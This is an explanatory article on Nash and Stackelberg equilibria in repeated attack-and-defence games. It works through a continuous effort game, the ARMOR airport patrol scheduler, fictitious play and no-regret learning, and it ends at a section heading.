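# Nash and Stackelberg equilibria in adversarial learning: when repeated attack and defence settles

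## Nash and Stackelberg equilibria, best responses and what settling means

Adversarial learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with models someone is trying to defeat. A spammer rewords messages until they pass a filter, the filter's operator retrains it on those messages, and the spammer rewords them again. Similar exchanges occur between airport police and attackers who watch their patrols, and between developers training a language model and an automated search for prompts that make it misbehave. Researchers often model such exchanges as a game between a defender, who chooses the model, filter or patrol, and an attacker, who tries to make it fail. An equilibrium of the game is a pair of strategies at which the exchange could settle. Repeated attack and defence may not reach an equilibrium, even in a game that has exactly one, because the players can keep cycling around it.

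Classical game theory mostly dealt with people choosing among a handful of options. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019) point out in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* that in adversarial learning, algorithms make the decisions, and a single decision may be the full set of weights of a neural network. The definitions of equilibrium carry over to decisions of this size better than the guarantees do.

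### Players, payoffs and strategies

The standard vocabulary comes from Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). Each player has a set of pure strategies, meaning single definite choices, and a payoff function, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' choices. Each player tries to maximise its own payoff. Many machine-learning papers instead have each player minimise a cost or loss, which is equivalent. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and its payoff is the expected payoff.

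A small game shows why players may need mixed strategies. A guard can watch one of two doors, and a thief tries one of them. The thief gets 1 if the guard is at the other door and −1 if not, and the guard's payoff is the opposite. Whichever doors they choose, one player would have done better by switching. If each chooses a door by tossing a fair coin, neither can improve their average payoff by doing anything else.

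The door game is zero-sum because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Games without this property are called general-sum, and they include most security problems, if only because both sides spend money on attack or defence.

When the choices are continuous, the shape of the payoffs starts to matter. A function $f$ is concave if

$$f(ts+(1-t)s') \ge t f(s)+(1-t)f(s')$$

for any two points $s, s'$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1, so that its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. It is convex if the inequality runs the other way. Concavity makes a player's problem easy: a choice that no small change improves is the best choice overall. A zero-sum game is convex-concave if its value is convex in the choice of the player who minimises it and concave in the choice of the player who maximises it.

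One game with continuous choices is enough to show almost everything that can happen. The defender picks an effort $x$ and the attacker an effort $y$, both between 0 and 10. Their payoffs are

$$u_D(x,y) = -y(10-x) - \tfrac{d}{2}x^2, \qquad u_A(x,y) = y(10-x) - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 .$$

The term $y(10-x)$ is the damage, which the defender loses and the attacker gains. The squared terms penalise each player's own effort, and $d$ sets how steeply the defender's penalty rises. These penalties make the game general-sum. Each player's payoff is concave in that player's own choice.

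### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a fixed strategy of the other. Write $B_A(x)$ for the attacker's best response to $x$ and $B_D(y)$ for the defender's best response to $y$. In the effort game, setting the derivative of each payoff to zero gives

$$B_A(x) = 10 - x, \qquad B_D(y) = \min(y/d,\ 10).$$

The attacker eases off as defence rises, while the defender works harder as attacks rise.

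A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(x^*,y^*)$ in which each strategy is a best response to the other:

$$u_D(x^*,y^*) \ge u_D(x,y^*) \ \text{ for all } x, \qquad u_A(x^*,y^*) \ge u_A(x^*,y) \ \text{ for all } y.$$

In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) said that one set of strategies "counters" another if each strategy in the first is a best response to the second, and defined an equilibrium as a set that counters itself. In the effort game, the two response lines cross at $x^* = 10/(1+d)$ and $y^* = 10d/(1+d)$. For $d=2$, $x=3.33$ and $y=6.67$, which gives the defender a payoff of −55.6 and the attacker 22.2.

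Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. Nash's 1951 proof defines a map that adjusts each player's mixed strategy. The map adds to each pure strategy's probability the amount the player would gain by switching to it, or zero if there is no gain, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Because the map is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that it leaves at least one combination of strategies unchanged. At that point no player can gain by switching to any pure strategy, so it is an equilibrium. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no reason to think that applying the map repeatedly would lead to one.

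When choices are continuous, concave payoffs can guarantee an equilibrium without the mixing that finite games may need. Rosen (1965) proved in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* that concave games have an equilibrium and that a stronger concavity requirement makes it unique. *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) identifies a class of games that meets the stronger requirement, in which each payoff is concave in the player's own action and convex in the other players' actions, with strict concavity for at least one player. The effort game belongs to this class because each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own effort and linear (hence convex) in the rival's, so its equilibrium is unique for every positive $d$.

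### Stackelberg equilibrium: one side commits first

So far neither player has seen the other's choice. In security this is often the wrong picture, since a defender has to publish a filter or run a patrol before anyone can attack it. A Stackelberg game has a leader, who commits to a strategy, and a follower, who sees the commitment and best-responds. With the defender leading, the equilibrium is the pair $(x^S, B_A(x^S))$ in which

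$$x^S \in \arg\max_x\ u_D\big(x,\ B_A(x)\big),$$

and with the attacker leading it is $(B_D(y^S), y^S)$ in which

$$y^S \in \arg\max_y\ u_A\big(B_D(y),\ y\big).$$

The leader optimises along the follower's response curve, whereas a player in a Nash equilibrium treats the other side's strategy as fixed.

For $d=2$, a defender who leads knows that the attacker will answer $x$ with $10-x$, and so maximises $-(10-x)^2 - x^2$. The defender therefore chooses $x=5$, and the attacker replies with $y=5$. An attacker who leads expects the defender to answer $y$ with $y/2$, and so maximises $10y - y^2$. The attacker again chooses $y=5$, but the defender replies with $x=2.5$.

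| Outcome for $d=2$ | $x$ | $y$ | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 3.33 | 6.67 | −55.6 | 22.2 |
| Defender leads | 5 | 5 | −50 | 12.5 |
| Attacker leads | 2.5 | 5 | −43.75 | 25 |

In both cases the leader does better than at the Nash equilibrium. Leading should not hurt, because the leader could always commit to its Nash strategy, and if the follower has only one best response, the Nash outcome follows. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a general version for two players that covers games in which the follower has more than one best response. The follower has no such guarantee, and the attacker loses almost half its Nash payoff when the defender leads. The defender does better as a follower than as a leader, because an attacker who leads holds back to avoid provoking more defence.

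The calculation assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoff function. But a defender usually does not know the attacker's aims and capabilities in advance, as Yang, Poovendran and Hespanha (2021) observe in *Adaptive learning in two-player Stackelberg games with application to network security*. Their method has the leader estimate the follower's response from past behaviour while adjusting its own action.

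A second difficulty arises when the follower has several best responses, because $B_A(x)$ is then a set and the leader's payoff depends on which member the follower picks. Under the optimistic rule the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and under the pessimistic rule it breaks them against the leader:

$$\text{optimistic: } \max_x \max_{y\in B_A(x)} u_D(x,y), \qquad \text{pessimistic: } \sup_x \min_{y\in B_A(x)} u_D(x,y).$$

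The second formula uses a supremum because the leader may be able to approach the best value without attaining it. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives an example in which the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. With the leader's payoff written first, Up gives (1, 1) against Left and (3, 0) against Right, while Down gives (0, 0) and (2, 1). Without commitment, the leader plays Up, which is better whatever the follower does, the follower answers Left, and each gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to a mixture. If it plays Down with 51 per cent probability, the follower still prefers Right and the leader's expected payoff is 2.49. At exactly 50 per cent, the follower is indifferent. An optimistic leader assumes the follower will then choose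 Right, and expects 2.5. A pessimistic leader assumes Left, which would give only 0.5, so it has to keep the probability of Down slightly above 50 per cent and can get arbitrarily close to 2.5 without reaching it.

Yang and colleagues, who adopt the pessimistic rule (in costs, which their players minimise), handle such cases with a near-optimal commitment, one that comes within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best value. They show that it exists under much weaker conditions than those usually used to guarantee a Nash equilibrium. For example, if the players can't toss coins to choose a door, the door game has no Nash equilibrium, but a guard who must commit to a door can still do so. The thief then takes the other one, so a Stackelberg equilibrium can be very bad for the leader.

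In two-player zero-sum games with mixed strategies, the choice between the two concepts matters much less. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most a player can guarantee when moving first equals the least the opponent can hold that player to, and Conitzer uses this to show that Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide in these games. Adding $y^2/2$ to the defender's payoff and $dx^2/2$ to the attacker's turns the effort game into a zero-sum game. Each player gains a term that only the other controls, so the best responses and the Nash equilibrium stay the same. For $d=2$, a defender who leads now chooses $x=3.33$, which is also the Nash effort. The advantage of leading in the original game comes entirely from the attacker's cost of effort, which the defender's original payoff does not include.

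### Alternating best response

Suppose now that nobody commits and the two sides take turns, each switching to its best response to the other's latest move. This is alternating best response, an idealised version of the filter operator who retrains after every new wave of spam. Start the effort game with no defence at all and $d=2$. The attacker answers $x=0$ with $y=10$, and play continues:

| Round | Defender's effort $x$ | Attacker's reply $y$ |
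|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 3.125 | 6.875 |
| 5 | 3.4375 | 6.5625 |

The distance from equilibrium halves every round and changes sign, so play closes in on (3.33, 6.67) from alternating sides.

In round 1 play reaches (5, 5), the Stackelberg equilibrium with the defender leading, but does not stay there. With the attacker at 5, the defender's best response is to cut its effort to 2.5, which raises its payoff from −50 to −43.75. This intermediate point, with $x=2.5$ and $y=5$, is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the attacker leading, and play leaves it too. The attacker then raises its effort to 7.5, and the defender ends near −55.6, worse off than if it had stayed at 5. A leader at a Stackelberg equilibrium generally wants to deviate once the follower has moved, and only a binding commitment prevents it. Conitzer makes the same point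 about the Up and Down game, where merely announcing Down achieves nothing because the follower can see that the leader would go back to Up. Retraining after every attack is more or less the opposite of commitment, so there is no reason to expect it to settle at the Stackelberg point.

A Stackelberg pair need not be a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each side just picks an effort level, though the literature's terminology can hide this. Naveiro and Ríos Insua describe the pair as a Nash equilibrium, which is correct for the sequential game they have in mind, where the attacker's strategy is a plan of replies to every possible defence.

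If defence is cheaper, with $d=0.5$, the unique Nash equilibrium moves to $x=6.67$, $y=3.33$, and each side's payoff is still concave in its own choice. But repeated best responses no longer settle. From $x=0$ the attacker plays 10. The defender's best response would be 20, but the limit is 10, so it plays 10. The attacker then drops to 0, the defender does the same, and the attacker returns to 10, so the cycle repeats forever. Play reaches this cycle even from a start close to the equilibrium. From $x=6.6$ the defender's efforts run 6.8, 6.4, 7.2, 5.6, 8.8, 2.4, and then hit the limit and join the cycle. Both sides do worse in the cycle than at equilibrium. With its four positions weighted equally, the defender averages −37.5 against −22.2 at equilibrium, and the attacker averages 0 against 5.6.

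A short derivation explains the difference between the two cases. Let $a$ be the slope of the defender's response curve at the equilibrium and $b$ the slope of the attacker's. If the defender is off by a small amount $e$, the attacker's reply is off by about $be$, and the defender's next move by about $abe$. After $n$ rounds the error is $(ab)^n e$. It dies out if

$$|ab| < 1$$

and grows if $|ab|>1$. In the effort game $a=1/d$ and $b=-1$, so the product is $-1/d$ and play converges when $d$ is above 1. At $d=1$ the error neither shrinks nor grows.

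The slopes themselves come from the second derivatives of the payoffs. Differentiating the conditions for a best response turns $|ab|<1$ into

$$\left|\frac{\partial^2 u_D}{\partial x\,\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial^2 u_A}{\partial x\,\partial y}\right| < \left|\frac{\partial^2 u_D}{\partial x^2}\cdot\frac{\partial^2 u_A}{\partial y^2}\right| .$$

The left side measures how strongly each player's incentives react to the other's choice, and the right side measures how sharply each player's payoff curves in that player's own choice. Concavity alone doesn't guarantee convergence, because it fixes only the signs of the two own-choice curvatures, and convergence depends on their size. A defender with low defence costs has a flat payoff curve, so it overreacts to changes in the attack.

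Hefti (2014), in *The relationship between stability and uniqueness in models*, gives the general condition for convergence when any number of players respond at the same time. Play converges from nearby starting points if and only if every eigenvalue of the matrix of response slopes is smaller than 1 in magnitude. With two players and one choice each, the eigenvalues are $\pm\sqrt{ab}$, so the condition is the same as when players take turns. Hefti also proves, for games that meet some regularity conditions, that if every equilibrium is stable there can be only one. However, a unique equilibrium need not be stable, as the effort game with $d=0.5$ shows. The zero-sum version of that game has the same best responses and is strictly convex-concave, so even a convex-concave game can cycle under alternating best response.

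The cycle depends on how the players adjust as well as on the payoffs. Suppose each side in turn moves only halfway towards its best response, still with $d=0.5$. From $(0, 10)$ play goes to (5, 7.5), (7.5, 5), (8.75, 3.13), (7.5, 2.81), (6.56, 3.13), and spirals in to the equilibrium. This fits another of Hefti's results, that in two-player games whose response slopes have opposite signs, uniqueness goes together with stability when players adjust continuously and gradually, but not when they jump straight to their best responses, as a defender does by retraining fully on the latest attack.

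### Four things that people call settling

When someone reports that an adversarial process has converged, they may mean any of several things, and these differ a good deal in strength.

The most demanding kind of convergence is last-iterate convergence, in which the players' latest strategies approach an equilibrium. The effort game with $d=2$ converges this way. Proofs usually show, as the slope argument does, that each update shrinks the distance to the equilibrium. *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) describes such contraction arguments as the standard technique. Last-iterate convergence is the kind that matters to an operator who always runs the newest filter.

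Much of the theory guarantees only that the average of all strategies played so far converges. If the guard and thief take turns best-responding in the door game, they keep switching doors forever, but each spends half the time at each door, which is the equilibrium mix. In two-player zero-sum games, the average comes close to equilibrium when both players have low regret, a result that *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) traces to Freund and Schapire in 1999. A player's regret is how much less the player earned than the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight. This idea is a natural fit for guard patrols, where it takes the form of playing against the opponent's average. Convergence of the last iterate, meaning the latest strategies, is harder to guarantee and sometimes slower. For the extragradient method,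 which takes a trial step before each real one, the known rate after $T$ rounds is of order $1/T$ for the average and $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the last iterate, according to *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*. The gap depends partly on how the learning rule is designed, since *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) shows how to convert a learning rule, for a large family of games, into a new one whose latest strategies are the old one's averages.

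An average can also converge to a point that isn't the equilibrium. In the cycle at $d=0.5$, the mean efforts approach (5, 5), but the equilibrium is at (6.67, 3.33). Someone who plotted only the running averages would see two flat lines and could miss that the efforts are still cycling.

Exploitability catches this mistake. It is the total that the players could gain by each switching alone to a best response:

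$$E(x,y) = \Big[\max_{x'} u_D(x',y) - u_D(x,y)\Big] + \Big[\max_{y'} u_A(x,y') - u_A(x,y)\Big].$$

Neither bracket can be negative, and both are zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. At the misleading average (5, 5) with $d=0.5$, the attacker cannot gain anything, but the defender can gain 6.25 by switching to full effort. Over the cycle, exploitability repeats the values 75, 50, 25, 50. With $d=2$, exploitability measured after each of the attacker's replies falls to a quarter of its previous value each round, from 25 to 6.25, 1.56 and 0.39.

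Papers define exploitability differently, so their figures may not be comparable. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) adds the two best-response payoffs, which equals $E$ in a zero-sum game because the current payoffs cancel. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) uses the sum of gains for general games and calls it total exploitability. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that the term "exploitability" traditionally applies only to two-player zero-sum games, and for those games it uses the larger of the two players' figures instead of their sum.

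*Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* (2022) minimises exploitability directly, with a penalty on large deviations. Evaluating $E$ even once requires finding both players' best responses. This takes a line of algebra in the effort game, but nobody can compute a best response exactly for a large neural network, and any attack or defence found by search gives only a lower bound on the true exploitability. A weaker test is whether any small change of strategy would help either player. If none would, the point is a local equilibrium, which becomes important with generative adversarial networks.

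Finally, a program may stop improving because it has run out of budget or because neither side has found a better move in the last thousand tries. Suppose a program plays the effort game with $d=2$, tests only efforts of 0, 5 and 10, and changes an effort only for a strict gain. Starting from $x=0$, the attacker moves to 10, the defender moves to 5, and the attacker then moves to 5. Against $y=5$ the defender gets −50 from no effort, −50 from an effort of 5 and −100 from an effort of 10, so it stays at 5 and the program halts at (5, 5). This pair of strategies survived every test the program ran, so the log would show it as stable, but the defender would have gained 6.25 by switching to an effort of 2.5, which the program never tried.

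## Guard patrols: finite games in which averages settle

The police at Los Angeles International Airport cannot watch every road and terminal at once. For a time they opened checkpoints on alternate days, a pattern that an observant attacker could have learned. In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR to choose checkpoints, and that November they also began using it to assign dog teams to terminals. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, treats the task as a Stackelberg game in which the police lead by committing to probabilities. An attacker who has watched for months may know that a road gets a checkpoint on 70 per cent of mornings, but not whether it will get one tomorrow.

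Patrols are easier to analyse than most adversarial problems because both sides choose from finite lists. The defender can also carry out a mixed strategy by drawing lots each morning, and so can use an average of past strategies.

### Computing a patrol to commit to

The payoffs in the ARMOR game depend on what an attacker could damage from each road, the type of attacker, and the chance of an arrest at the checkpoint, which falls as traffic gets heavier. The game is not zero-sum, because even a captured attacker may gain from the publicity.

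Suppose first that there is only one kind of attacker, whose payoffs the police know. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, set out the standard method, which takes the attacker's options one at a time. For each option $j$, it looks for the probabilities $x_i$ on the defender's options that are best for the defender, provided that $j$ is a best response to them:

$$\max_x \sum_i x_i\,u_D(i,j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i\,u_A(i,j)\ \ge\ \sum_i x_i\,u_A(i,j')\ \text{ for every } j',\quad \sum_i x_i=1,\quad x_i\ge 0 .$$

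With $j$ fixed, the objective and constraints are linear in $x$, so this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The defender solves one program for each $j$ and keeps the best result. Some programs may have no solution, because no patrol makes that option the attacker's best choice. Considering only pure responses is enough, because an attacker willing to mix several options is also willing to play any one of them.

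The method uses the optimistic tie rule. The constraint lets $j$ tie with other options, and the objective is calculated as if the attacker then chooses $j$. As in the Up and Down game, a defender who doubts that the attacker will do so can usually shift the probabilities slightly to break the tie and lose almost nothing.

Several kinds of attacker make the problem much larger. In the biggest ARMOR game, the police had 784 ways to place their dog teams, and each attacker could attack one of seven terminals or not attack at all. With four kinds of attacker, these eight options give $8^4 = 4{,}096$ combinations of responses, each needing its own linear program. ARMOR instead solves a single integer program that uses 0-or-1 variables to mark each attacker's response. In tests on a week of dog patrols, it solved the four-attacker game within 80 seconds, whereas solving separate linear programs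 could handle at most two kinds of attacker within a 20-minute limit.

Most of the evidence that the schedules are good comes from the model itself. By the model's payoffs, three dog teams placed by ARMOR did better than six placed uniformly at random, scoring 1.37 against −1.47 on the Friday that Pita and colleagues examined. In the field, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints made several arrests, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car, but Pita and colleagues point out that there was no controlled comparison. The deployment also doesn't show that repeated play settles, because the police compute the equilibrium before anyone moves.

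### When the attacker cannot see the patrol

The Stackelberg model assumes that the attacker studies the patrol before choosing a target. Some attackers won't, and undercover officers are hard to observe. If the attacker chooses without observing the patrol, Nash equilibrium is the more natural concept. A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker has observed the patrol therefore seems to face a dilemma between the Stackelberg and Nash strategies.

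Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, show that the defender often doesn't have to choose between a Stackelberg strategy and a Nash strategy. In their security games the attacker picks one target, and each side's payoff depends on which target that is and whether a guard covers it. Coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. If a guard who can cover a set of targets can also choose to cover only some of them, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. The airport game meets this condition, since each checkpoint or dog team covers a single place, and under a minor restriction on the payoffs the defender has just one such strategy.

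The proof uses a zero-sum version of the game, in which the defender's payoffs are the attacker's with the sign reversed. The defender has the same Nash strategies in both games; only the attacker's probabilities need rescaling. In the zero-sum version, a defender's Nash strategy keeps the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. Suppose a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could then do better by adding coverage to all the attacker's favourite targets while keeping them the favourites, so the original strategy could not have been optimal.

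The theorem does not quite cover ARMOR as deployed, because Korzhyk and colleagues leave out games with several kinds of attacker. It can also fail for air marshals, who fly round trips and cannot cover only the outward leg. In one of their examples, a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker never wants to attack 3 or 4. If the guard covers the first pair with probability $c$, the attacker expects $5-3c$ from target 1 and $4-c$ from target 2. The defender, oddly, gains from an attack on target 1, which gives it $9+c$, but gets $-3+c$ from an attack on target 2. The best commitment is $c=0.5$, which makes the attacker indifferent. Under the tie rule it then attacks target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. Without the tie rule, the guard can choose $c=0.49$, which makes target 1 strictly better for the attacker and lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.01.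 In simultaneous play, the guard has no reason to cover targets that nobody attacks, so it always covers the first pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

Nash and Stackelberg equilibria can also differ when the attacker can hit several targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues give a game with one guard, three targets and two simultaneous attacks, in which an attack on target 1 gives the defender a payoff of −11 if the target is unguarded and −10 if it is guarded. Guarding target 1 hardly reduces the loss from an attack, but it deters the attacker. The Stackelberg guard therefore protects target 1 two thirds of the time, and the attacks fall on the other two targets, for a total defender payoff of −5. At the Nash equilibrium, the guard ignores target 1 because the attacker doesn't see the guard's choice and so can't be deterred by it, and the defender gets −12.5.

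To see how common such cases are, they generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With one attack, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games, even when guards had to cover fixed sets of two or three targets. Failures were common with two or three attacks, so a defender facing coordinated attacks has to decide whether the attacker is observing its patrols.

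### Two targets worth 3 and 1

Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 3 and 1. An attacker who hits the unguarded target gains its value and the guard loses the same amount; an attack on the guarded target yields nothing. If the guard covers target 1 with probability $p$, the attacker expects $3(1-p)$ from target 1 and $p$ from target 2. The linear program for an attack on target 1 raises $p$ to 3/4, beyond which the attacker would switch to target 2. The program for an attack on target 2 lowers $p$ to 3/4. So the guard covers target 1 three quarters of the time and the attacker expects 0.75. Because the game is zero-sum, this is also the guard's Nash equilibrium strategy. In that equilibrium, the attacker hits target 1 only a quarter of the time.

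Under alternating best response, a guard at target 1 sends the attacker to target 2. The guard follows, the attacker moves to target 1, the guard follows again, and the cycle repeats, so the guard spends half its time at each target. If the police published that average as their patrol, an attacker could hit target 1 every time and earn 1.5, twice the equilibrium payoff. In the game with two doors, the same averaging gave the right answer only because the doors were equally valuable. The values don't affect the cycle, because the best response to a single move is the same whether target 1 is worth 3 or 300.

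### Fictitious play

In 1951 Brown proposed a remedy, fictitious play, in which each side best-responds in every round to the average of all the other's past moves. Values now matter, because the guard weights each target's value by how often it has been hit.

In the run below, both sides start at target 1, move simultaneously and break ties in favour of target 1. After five rounds the attacker has hit target 1 once and target 2 four times. Since $3\times1$ is less than $1\times4$, the guard moves to target 2. The averages and their exploitability are calculated at the end of each block of rounds.

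| Rounds | Guard at | Attacker at | Guard's average on target 1 | Attacker's average on target 1 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2–5 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 6–7 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 9–13 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 14–29 | 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 30–35 | 2 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
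| 36–38 | 2 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 39–49 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The guard's average swings around 3/4, and the swings get smaller. Its peaks fall from 0.90 in round 29 to 0.86 in round 85, and its low points rise from 0.63 to 0.68 to 0.71. The individual moves never settle. The guard stays at target 1 for 21 rounds, at target 2 for 9, then at target 1 for 47, and an attacker who could see the current move would profit every time. The police should therefore run the procedure on a computer and patrol according to the average.

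Robinson proved in 1951 that this works in every finite zero-sum game. As Moon (2026) states the theorem in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, the averages approach the set of Nash equilibria from any starting point and under any tie-breaking rule. The airport game is not zero-sum, but in a security game with a single attack, the guard has the same Nash strategies as in the zero-sum twin. Planners can therefore run fictitious play on the twin and use the guard's average.

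When a game has many equilibria, average play can approach the set of equilibria without settling on any one of them. Suppose a guard earns 1 for being at the attacked target and 0 otherwise, and the attacker has a third option that gives the guard 1/4 wherever it stands. At equilibrium the attacker always takes that option, and the guard may cover target 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Moon proves that in games of this kind no tie-breaking rule can make the guard's average converge to a single point if it starts outside the equilibrium set. Exploitability still goes to zero, so the average is still a good patrol, but a program that runs until the average stops moving might never finish.

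### How slowly the averages settle

Robinson's argument gives a bound on exploitability of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ after $t$ rounds, where one side has $m$ options and the other has $n$. With two targets, each side has two options and the bound is of order $1/\sqrt t$. This fits the table, where exploitability times $\sqrt t$ stays between about 0.9 and 1.3 in every row. For a zero-sum game as large as ARMOR's, with 784 options against 8, the exponent is −1/790, so halving the guaranteed exploitability would take $2^{790}$ times as many rounds.

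Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is $1/\sqrt t$ for every zero-sum game. In rock-paper-scissors, both players make the same moves, in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, so $t$ rounds contain about $\sqrt t$ switches. Each player's best cumulative score can rise only around a switch, and by a bounded amount, so it grows like $\sqrt t$. Exploitability is twice that score divided by $t$, which gives the $1/\sqrt t$ rate.

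The conjecture is false. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) showed that convergence can be much slower than conjectured, but its examples relied on breaking ties between best responses in the least helpful way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) removed this dependence with a ten-option game in which exploitability falls only like $t^{-1/3}$ and no ties occur after the first move. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long stretch before moving to the next, and the payoffs between copies undo much of the progress.

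In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that there is no limit to how slow the polynomial rate can be. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ options per player in which exploitability falls like $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after the first move. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and formalised the proof in the proof assistant Lean. With 76 options the rate is $t^{-1/8}$, so halving the exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at Karlin's rate. These games are specially built, and it is still not known which ordinary games keep Karlin's rate.

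Fictitious play mixes each new best response into the average with weight $1/(t+1)$. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the weight in each round to minimize exploitability, subject to a small minimum weight that stops the procedure from getting stuck at a tie. They prove that exploitability after $T$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $T$, where the constant depends on the game. The method needs both sides' payoffs and the same weight for both, so it is better suited to a planner solving a known game than to describing two opponents learning from each other.

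### Shapley's game

Outside zero-sum games, even the averages can fail to settle. Shapley published the first example in 1964, a game with three options per player. A standard version can be described as a patrol of three targets. The guard gets 1 for being at the attacked target, and the attacker gets 1 for hitting the next target after the guard's, with target 3 followed by target 1. All other payoffs are 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides choose each target a third of the time.

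When fictitious play starts with both sides at target 1 and ties go to the lowest-numbered target, the guard spends 3 rounds at target 1, then 11 at target 2, 28 at target 3 and 65 at target 1 again. Eventually each run is a little more than twice as long as the one before, so the latest run always outweighs much of the earlier play. The guard's average therefore keeps swinging, and by the end of each run the current target accounts for close to 60 per cent of the guard's rounds so far. In rock-paper-scissors the runs also lengthen, but each becomes a smaller share of the total.

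The attacker's payoff in this game depends on exactly where the guard is, not only on whether the attacked target is covered, so this is not a security game in the sense of Korzhyk and colleagues. The example still shows that the theorem depends on the players' payoffs being opposed, and that averages are not guaranteed to settle without that condition.

### No-regret learning

Fictitious play switches entirely to whichever option has the best record, while no-regret methods shift smoothly towards options with better records. In the multiplicative-weights method, each side keeps a weight on every option and plays each option with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each option's weight by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is what the option would have earned in that round and $\eta$ is a step size.

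The link between regret and equilibrium takes only a few lines. Let $u$ now be the attacker's payoff in a zero-sum game, and let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the guard's and attacker's mixed strategies in round $t$, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ after $T$ rounds. The two players' total regrets are

$$R_A=\max_{a}\sum_t u(x_t,a)-\sum_t u(x_t,y_t),\qquad R_G=\sum_t u(x_t,y_t)-\min_{g}\sum_t u(g,y_t).$$

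When they are added, the payoffs actually earned cancel. Since expected payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities, what remains is

$$\frac{R_A+R_G}{T}=\max_a u(\bar x,a)-\min_g u(g,\bar y)=E(\bar x,\bar y).$$

So the exploitability of the averages equals the players' combined regret per round. With a suitable step size, multiplicative weights keeps a player's regret over $T$ rounds to order $\sqrt{T\ln n}$, where $n$ is the player's number of options, whatever the opponent does. The averages therefore approach equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ in every finite zero-sum game, including those built to slow fictitious play down, and the speed depends only weakly on the number of options. Under alternating best response in the game with two targets, however, the players' combined regret grows by 1 per round on average, so the exploitability of the averages stays at 1.

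Low regret does not make the latest strategies settle. In the same game, let $p$ be the probability that the guard covers target 1 and $q$ the probability that the attacker hits it. With very small steps, multiplicative weights becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=4q-1,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=3-4p .$$

Differentiation shows that the product $p^3(1-p)\,q\,(1-q)^3$ stays constant during play. It is largest at the equilibrium, $p=3/4$ and $q=1/4$, so play that starts anywhere else circles the equilibrium on a closed loop and never converges to it. The averages over each loop still equal the equilibrium values. After one full loop $p$ returns to its starting value, so the left side of the first equation adds up to zero, and the average of $q$ over the loop is exactly 1/4. By the same argument, the average of $p$ is 3/4.

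Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved a general version in 2018. In zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every option, the continuous-time versions of a large family of no-regret methods keep returning arbitrarily close to where they started, from almost every starting point. With fixed-size steps, the methods spiral outward, because each step follows the tangent to the loop and lands slightly outside it. A guard who always used the latest probabilities would therefore drift further from equilibrium over time, though the average of those probabilities would still make a good patrol.

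### Growing the lists with double oracle

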